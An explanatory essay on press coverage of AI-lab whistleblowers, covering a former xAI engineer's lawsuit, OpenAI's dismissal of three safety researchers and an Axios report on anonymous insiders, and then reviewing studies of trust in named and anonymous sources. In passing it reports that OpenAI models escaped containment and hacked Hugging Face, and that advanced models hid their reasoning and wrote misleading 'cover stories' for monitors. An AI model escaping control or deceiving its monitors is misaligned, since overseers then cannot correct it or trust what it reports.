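On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court, seeking damages for retaliation and wrongful discharge. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal, describes his allegations. Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early hires and rose to a leading position within months. He says he complained repeatedly that the company was neglecting safety as it developed its chatbot, Grok. By his account, Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's directives and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

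Some of this should be documented. A calendar could show whether Kim had a presentation coming up, and emails might show what Musk had told Ba to do. Suspicious timing would help Kim, but xAI might still be able to show that Ba had decided earlier or for another reason.

Kim's lawyers also had to fit a complaint about AI safety into employment law. California's general whistleblower statute covers only reports of lawbreaking. SB 53, a newer state AI law, also protects some employees who warn of catastrophic danger, but it took effect in January 2026, after Ba had fired Kim. The lawsuit therefore claims that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. xAI could reply that a warning about future lawbreaking is not a report of a violation. Reuters opened its article with Kim's concerns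 about the risks AI poses to humanity, which are more newsworthy than the alleged lawbreaking but a weaker basis for a legal claim.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. A law firm's blog post, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, places the case in Santa Clara County Superior Court. By early December 2026 no ruling or settlement appears to have become public, and neither does any answer from xAI.

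Reporters had only one side's account, and most headline writers made that clear. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* (Berg, 2026) and Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) put the attribution near the front. TechCrunch's headline, *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026), began with the firing and ended with "new lawsuit claims". eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) followed the same order. Headlines in this order are accurate only if the last words are kept, and eWeek dropped them from the shorter title of its web page. The TechCrunch and eWeek articles were more cautious than their headlines and described Kim as having "left" xAI.

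OECD's *xAI Faces Lawsuit Over Unsafe AI Practices and Harmful Content Generation* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, omits the attribution. Its AI-generated summary states that Kim sued "after being fired for raising safety concerns", though he would have to prove that this was why he was fired. The law firm used almost the same words in the title of its blog post.

Reporters also differed over whether to open with Kim's new job. The week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, announced that he was its president. Reuters mentioned this in its first sentence, while Bloomberg and Law360 opened by describing him only as a former engineer. Reuters made the better choice, because the head of an AI safety group has an obvious interest in a story about a company that punishes safety work. But the job does little to discredit his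 account, because the complaints he describes would date from 2025 or earlier, before he held it. Reuters also noted that he sued days before SpaceX's planned share offering, the largest ever. The timing gave him publicity and perhaps bargaining power, but it is irrelevant to why Ba fired him.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. The Journal did not name them in the first version of its story but later, citing anonymous sources, identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information". People who spoke to the Journal made the more specific allegation that the three had given it to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's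 Fox Business article, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

Kokotajlo chose to put his name to his criticism in 2024 and chose when to do it, but these three had no say in whether or when they were named. They later wrote that they had not told the media about their dismissals and would much rather have stayed out of the spotlight. For a week, the public knew them mainly as people accused of misconduct.

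Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company responded on X the next day, saying an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Each of the three also posted a short account on X, and Forlini compared these accounts in Fortune's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

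| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator; OpenAI told him this verbally | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time | His messages to METR and the rules then in force |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, had asked IT to remove the access, and opened a sensitive email by accident | Her requests to IT and her report to the executive, which she says she made within minutes |
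| Balesni | The letter gives none | He removed sensitive details before sharing materials and kept his managers informed | The materials and his messages to managers |

OpenAI and the three researchers may disagree about less than the coverage suggested. By the researchers' own account, Korbak communicated closely with METR, Balesni gave materials to outsiders and Wang opened an email she should not have seen. The main question is whether OpenAI's rules allowed what Korbak and Balesni did, and whether Wang's mistake deserved dismissal. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", but the three say it was still developing those for Korbak's investigation "in real time". OpenAI could do much to resolve this by publishing the rules and the dates it adopted them, without revealing anything the researchers had shared.

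OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specifics. A company can have good reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal, such as protecting confidential information or avoiding a lawsuit, but OpenAI's silence left the three dismissed employees to answer rumours. They denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported security concerns about OpenAI's Astra model. They also mentioned allegations about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. Neither charge appears in the OpenAI statements that the press quoted, so many readers must have first learned of them from the employees themselves.

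METR might have helped clarify the dismissals. OpenAI had asked the nonprofit to investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's escaped models hacked Hugging Face, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. METR knows what he told it, though not necessarily what OpenAI had authorised him to say. It does not appear to have commented publicly on the dismissals. No one has confirmed that METR was the organisation the Journal's sources meant, and OpenAI did not connect the firings with METR in its reply to Fortune.

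Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". In 2024 the company dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The repeated dismissals could mean that OpenAI uses its secrecy rules to remove critics, or that safety researchers break those rules more often because their work brings them into contact with outsiders. The protection from retaliation that the June 2024 signers wanted would not settle such a case, since a company can always say it dismissed someone for another reason.

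### Was it a firing or a safety dispute?

Before the letter came out, most headlines repeated OpenAI's accusation. Fox Business described the fired researchers as "accused of sharing confidential company information", while CBS published *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026). CBS properly attributed the charge to OpenAI but adopted the company's gentle phrase "parts ways" and left out that the three worked on safety. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026), a trade press article of 2 October, was an exception. Its headline presented the firings as a conflict of principles before the researchers had said anything.

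A week later the emphasis had changed. CBS now called them "AI safety researchers" and used the word "firing", though it still led with OpenAI's defense. ABC News ran the Associated Press report as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Anyone reading only the headline would conclude from the word "in" that the dispute had caused the firings. OpenAI denied this in the article, saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

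*OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), an AFP report carried by BNN Bloomberg, put the researchers' side first and the company's denial in a second sentence. It gave both sides but overstated what the three had jointly claimed. In their letter, they wrote that they had followed the company's norms, that the norms seemed to be shifting, and that OpenAI should not use their dismissal as a "pretext" for abandoning outside audits. They did not write that OpenAI had fired them for giving warnings. Balesni went further on X, where he said he believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. Wang came close to saying the same. As with the June 2024 letter, reporters found a stronger accusation outside the shared text and attributed it to the whole group.

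Fortune's headline described the three as "involved in the Hugging Face hack investigation", but Forlini's article explains that only Korbak and Balesni had worked on it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) had the safest wording, reporting two facts that nobody contested and leaving open why the researchers were dismissed.

None of these headlines mentioned what the three wanted. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", to set out how staff may work with outside organisations, and not to build models that are harder to monitor. They did not ask for their jobs back. Researchers currently watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which works only if that reasoning is visible and honest. The Associated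 Press did report the requests about evaluators and monitoring.

The three also claimed that the way OpenAI handled the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, since people who don't know what they're allowed to say tend to be overly cautious. But they no longer worked at OpenAI and quoted nobody who did, though employees who were afraid would be unlikely to confirm it under their own names.

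### The unnamed insiders

Six weeks later, many insiders did talk to a reporter, anonymously. On 24 November Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Sources also said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

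A current employee would probably not say all this by name. They would be describing confidential tests of unreleased products, and OpenAI had just dismissed three people over sensitive information. Some of the sources also criticised their bosses, saying executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Anonymity let Mills report an argument still going on inside two companies, while Kim could describe xAI only as it was when he left, nine months before he sued.

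Because the sources were anonymous, readers got less detail. Mills's sources came from "inside and outside those companies", so an unknown number were not employees of Anthropic or OpenAI. She did not say how many people she meant by "many employees", or whether the models that wrote cover stories belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI or both. Her two dozen sources could also have been repeating the same few internal reports. One researcher told her that if companies went on making models smarter than people, the models would "be able to trick us successfully". The Associated Press's rules would not allow an anonymous source to make such a prediction, however well placed the source was.

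Public evidence supports parts of the Axios story. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so at least one company had a model well ahead of what it sold. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI had failed to contain unreleased models at least once. The strongest support from named sources on monitoring comes from the dismissed researchers. Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to follow, and the three wrote that the monitorability of the most advanced models "is degrading". They did not claim that models were inventing cover stories. Readers also can't rule out that one or more of them spoke to Axios, in which case the letter and the article would not be fully independent.

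Mills's article appeared under the headline "AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release". The word "ever" was an overstatement, because some of her sources thought the problem was fixable. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) repeated it, attributing the claim only with the word "Report" at the end of the headline. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) escalated the staffers' fear to terror and put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, though the phrase was in neither Axios's headline nor its page title. Both sites were repeating Axios and added no new evidence.

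Neither company denied the report. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Insiders were debating whether to keep the strongest models in-house, and Anthropic's spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. These answers were too general for readers to check what had happened in any test.

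OpenAI's November statements were at least about the models. In October the company had mostly discussed the conduct of three people. That was natural in a story about dismissals, but it meant that the statements quoted in the press did not address the three people's warning about monitoring. In November OpenAI had no named critic whose conduct it could discuss.

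## Experiments and surveys on whether readers trust named sources more

In November 2026, AI lab employees told Axios, without giving their names, that they feared their companies' unreleased models. Six weeks earlier, the three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed signed a letter with a related warning. Surveys give some support to the idea that readers find named sources more believable, but experiments have had mixed results, and one that used a whistleblowing story found hardly any difference.

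### What people say about anonymous sources

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 10,300 American adults in February and March 2020. In *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories*, Gottfried and Walker (2020) reported that 67 per cent thought journalists should use anonymous sources only in special cases, while 15 per cent thought using them was always acceptable and 18 per cent thought it never was. Sixty-eight per cent said an anonymous source had at least some influence on whether they found a story credible, but only 21 per cent said it had a great deal of influence.

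These answers show how much people think anonymity affects them, but not whether it makes them more or less trusting. Most presumably meant that it made them more doubtful, since people who never accept anonymous sources were the most likely to report a great deal of influence. But a reader could also think that someone who has to hide must know something important. People also do not always predict their own reactions well, which is one reason to run experiments.

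Republicans objected to anonymous sources much more than Democrats did, with 29 per cent calling them never acceptable, against 8 per cent of Democrats. Donald Trump was president at the time, and Americans were arguing about an unnamed official who had attacked him in The New York Times, so many Republicans may have been thinking of leaks against their own side. Complaints about AI safety divide the parties less clearly. A Democrat and a Republican led the September 2024 Senate hearing together, and both welcomed the witnesses.

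If most people accept anonymity only in special cases, they need to know why a source is unnamed. Only 42 per cent of Americans told Pew that news outlets did well at explaining how they choose or find their sources. *Designing Transparency Cues in Online News Platforms to Promote Trust* (2021) cites another survey, in which readers worried that outlets were needlessly leaving out their reasons for granting anonymity. The paper suggests that news sites show those reasons and what else supports the claim. In July 2024, The Washington Post told readers that its three sources on the GPT-4o tests were unnamed because they feared retaliation.

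Readers say they weigh other things besides a source's identity. Gramlich (2021), in *Trust depends on who publishes stories*, reported on a Pew survey in which 86 per cent of Americans called the sources in a story at least somewhat important for judging whether to trust it. For the news organisation, the figure was 88 per cent, and for their own gut instinct, 77 per cent.

### The same story with and without a name

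In an experiment, researchers can change only how a story describes its source and randomly assign readers to each version. If one group finds the story more credible, the description of the source is the likely reason.

Researchers who have tested whether readers trust named sources more have reached different conclusions. Miglena Sternadori and Esther Thorson titled their 2009 article "Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories". Smith (2007), in *Impact Of Unnamed Sources On Credibility Not Certain*, found that people rated a whistleblowing story as similarly credible whether its sources were named or not. Duffy (2014), in *Anonymous Sources*, a history of newsroom norms, notes that Smith also found that people believed stories about personal allegations less when the sources were unnamed.

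Todor Markov's description of Altman as "a person of low integrity" is a personal allegation, whereas the claim that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval is closer to whistleblowing. If Smith is right, Markov gained more credibility by giving his name than someone reporting a missed safety review would have. Readers may suspect a grudge behind an anonymous insult but understand why a whistleblower would want to hide, though this is a guess. Sternadori and Thorson's title, however, makes no exception for whistleblowers.

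Pjesivac and Rui (2014) ran an experiment with 620 people in the United States and China, two countries where they expected journalistic standards to differ. Both Americans and Chinese found stories with only anonymous sources less credible than stories with identified ones. Readers may react differently to articles that mix anonymous and named sources, such as the Post's on the GPT-4o tests, which limits how far the finding applies to coverage of AI companies.

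Duncan, Culver and colleagues tested newsroom rules on naming and quoting. They used a political story that relied on a researcher, and varied whether it named its source, whether it quoted the source directly, and what political connection the source had to the story. They also asked participants whether the researcher's words had been a direct quote, defined as words between quotation marks, which is a way to check whether people noticed the change. They then compared credibility ratings for each change separately and for the changes in combination.

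Each change made little or no difference by itself, but together they discernibly changed credibility. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the others. A name might help a source with no stake in the story but hurt one whose name reveals a tie to a political party or, as Markov's did, to a competing company. If naming helps in some stories and hurts in others, the findings of Smith and of Sternadori and Thorson could both be correct for the stories they used.

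### Documents, outlets and a promise of checking

Attributing a claim to a document may increase readers' trust more than attributing it to a person. Sparks and Wagner (2025), in *Audience perceptions of government documents as news sources*, found that people rated information from government and other elite sources as more credible than that from other common sources. The Brechner Center (2025), where Sparks had once been a research aide, described one of their experiments in *Study: Citing records in news stories increases credibility*. In it, 1,210 US residents read stories that credited the same information to public records, academic experts, social media or no source. Participants rated the versions citing public records as more credible than all the others, including those citing experts. They rated the versions citing social media as no more credible than those citing no source.

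Sparks and Wagner tested routine stories about bridge safety, food recalls and water quality, and the records came from governments. The July 2024 letter to the SEC was also a document, but a lawyer wrote it for one side of a dispute. Some readers may have trusted it as much as a bridge inspection report, though Sparks and Wagner did not test that. Their result for social media is more worrying for the researchers OpenAI dismissed. Mikita Balesni made his strongest accusation on X, so a reporter who quoted it accurately and named him might still have made the story less convincing by mentioning X.

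The outlet's name can also make a claim more believable. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 WhatsApp users in the UK messages containing true or false news, attributed either to BBC News or to no source. People found the messages more credible when they carried the BBC's name. A reputable outlet may therefore partly compensate for an unnamed source. An outlet's name could also make a claim less believable as it spreads. When Raw Story and TMZ repeated the Axios report, readers who distrusted either site had a new reason to dismiss it.

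The American Press Institute described an experiment in which people rated the credibility of different ways of gathering news. Adding a sentence saying that the journalist had checked the information against other information raised the average rating from 3.51 to 3.85. Participants saw no evidence of the checking, so a careless outlet could presumably get the same benefit as a careful one.

### What readers make of a whistleblower

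In *Stakeholders' Attributions of Whistleblowers* (2022), Brian Richardson and Johny Garner varied whether a whistleblower's motive was altruistic or selfish and whether the whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing. Both groups of participants, university alumni and members of fraternities and sororities, found innocent whistleblowers more credible than complicit ones. The fraternity and sorority members also found altruistic whistleblowers more credible than selfish ones, but Richardson and Garner did not report the same result for the alumni.

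Complicity could be a problem for people who leave AI companies, because many of them spent years helping to build or test the systems they criticise. But someone who joined OpenAI believing it was careful and later changed their mind is in a different position from someone who knowingly took part in wrongdoing.

Readers can't see a person's motive, so they have to guess it from facts such as whether the person went to a regulator or a newspaper and what they stood to gain. Devin Kim sued xAI for damages, whereas Markov said he would lose money if the side he supported won. Reporters were right to print such details, but the alumni result suggests some readers may not give them much weight.

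None of these experiments varied how much the whistleblower had risked, how senior they were or whether they had sued. They therefore can't show whether people believed Kokotajlo more because he had risked $1.7 million. In an essay summarised by the University of North Texas, Richardson and Joseph McGlynn list the level of risk among five things that make a whistleblower seem heroic, but they based the list on earlier research into whistleblowers' own experiences, not readers' opinions.

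*Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure* reports a preliminary experiment in which a single news story used either a whistleblower or an official as its source. Conservatives trusted the whistleblower more, and liberals trusted the official more. This seems at odds with Pew's finding that Republicans were more hostile to anonymous sources. Perhaps many conservatives distrust officials and the press but have nothing against an insider who speaks out against their organisation. It is unclear whether this would favour the former employee or the company in a dispute between them.

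Duncan, Perryman and Shaughnessy (2021), in *Same Scandal, Different Standards*, asked 591 people what journalists should reveal in a story about a whistleblower scandal. Their answers depended partly on how their ideology related to the publisher and to the target of the accusation. Only 239 of them, about 40 per cent, passed the checks on whether they had noticed what the researchers changed. People scrolling past a headline probably notice even less, so many may miss the difference between "illegally barred" and "allegedly barred".

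Among those who passed, people who saw a longer editor's note wanted more details revealed than people who saw a short one (an average of 3.14 against 2.45). This is awkward for newsrooms that hope to reassure readers by explaining themselves, since the details readers want may identify the source.

Newspapers may also encourage readers to be suspicious of whistleblowers. A researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder and a British colleague studied how four large US newspapers described whistleblowers before, during and after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance. Their preliminary results were mostly discouraging for whistleblowers.

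### From one short story to a dispute lasting years

None of these experiments was designed to test whether readers believe people who have worked at AI companies, so applying their results to OpenAI takes some guesswork. Participants typically read a short news story and rate it immediately. The report of Kokotajlo's claim about the India test included a denial from Microsoft, which the company later reversed. An experiment that measured belief on the day the claim appeared would have missed the reversal.

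Experimenters also keep the claim the same while they add or remove a name, which rarely happens in real reporting. If Axios had insisted on names, for instance, it might have had a much vaguer story or none at all. An experiment can show how much credibility a claim loses when its source is anonymous, but not whether readers would have been better off without the claim.

A name is also less useful in an experiment than in public life. Most people had never heard of Daniel Kokotajlo in June 2024, so his name was useful mainly because reporters could look into his background, which nobody can do with an invented name.

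A believable claim may still be false. Reporterzy.info's *How do we assess news credibility?* summarises an analysis by Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay of 67 experiments, with nearly 200,000 participants in 40 countries. In the great majority of cases, people rated true news as more credible than false news. But fact-checkers had already been able to establish which items were true, and nobody outside the companies could easily do that for the India claim in June 2024.

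### An experiment on AI company insiders

A better test would vary both the name and the kind of claim. Participants would read one of four versions of a story about an invented AI company, so that their opinions of Altman or Musk would not affect the result.

| | Specific claim | General claim |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Maria Keller, a former safety researcher, says the company released a model in November before its review board had approved it | Maria Keller, a former safety researcher, says the company puts product launches ahead of safety |
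| Anonymous | A former safety researcher says the company released a model in November before its review board had approved it | A former safety researcher says the company puts product launches ahead of safety |

Every version would give the source the same job and include the same denial from the company. Participants would rate the chance that the claim is true from 0 to 100, and separately rate the researcher's honesty, because a reader may think Keller is sincere but mistaken. They would then say whether the story had named its source. The main analysis should include people who get this wrong, since removing them could leave groups that differ in more than the version they read.

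A name might matter more for the general claim, which depends heavily on the speaker's judgement. If naming Keller added 10 points to belief in the general claim and 4 to belief in the specific one, the interaction would be 6 points. Detecting an interaction requires a large sample. If naming had a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary, researchers would need about 800 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For an interaction of the same size, they would need about 3,100, roughly five times as many as Pjesivac and Rui had.

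A week later, the researchers could tell half the participants that the company had admitted the early release, then ask everyone again. This would show whether readers of the anonymous version changed their minds as readily as readers of the named one, and how many still remembered only the denial.

To find out whether names help readers judge correctly, the researchers would also need real claims that someone has since confirmed or disproved. Suppose adding names raised average belief in the true claims from 50 to 60, and in the false ones from 40 to 50. Readers would trust both more, but the gap would still be 10 points, so they would be no better at telling true claims from false ones.
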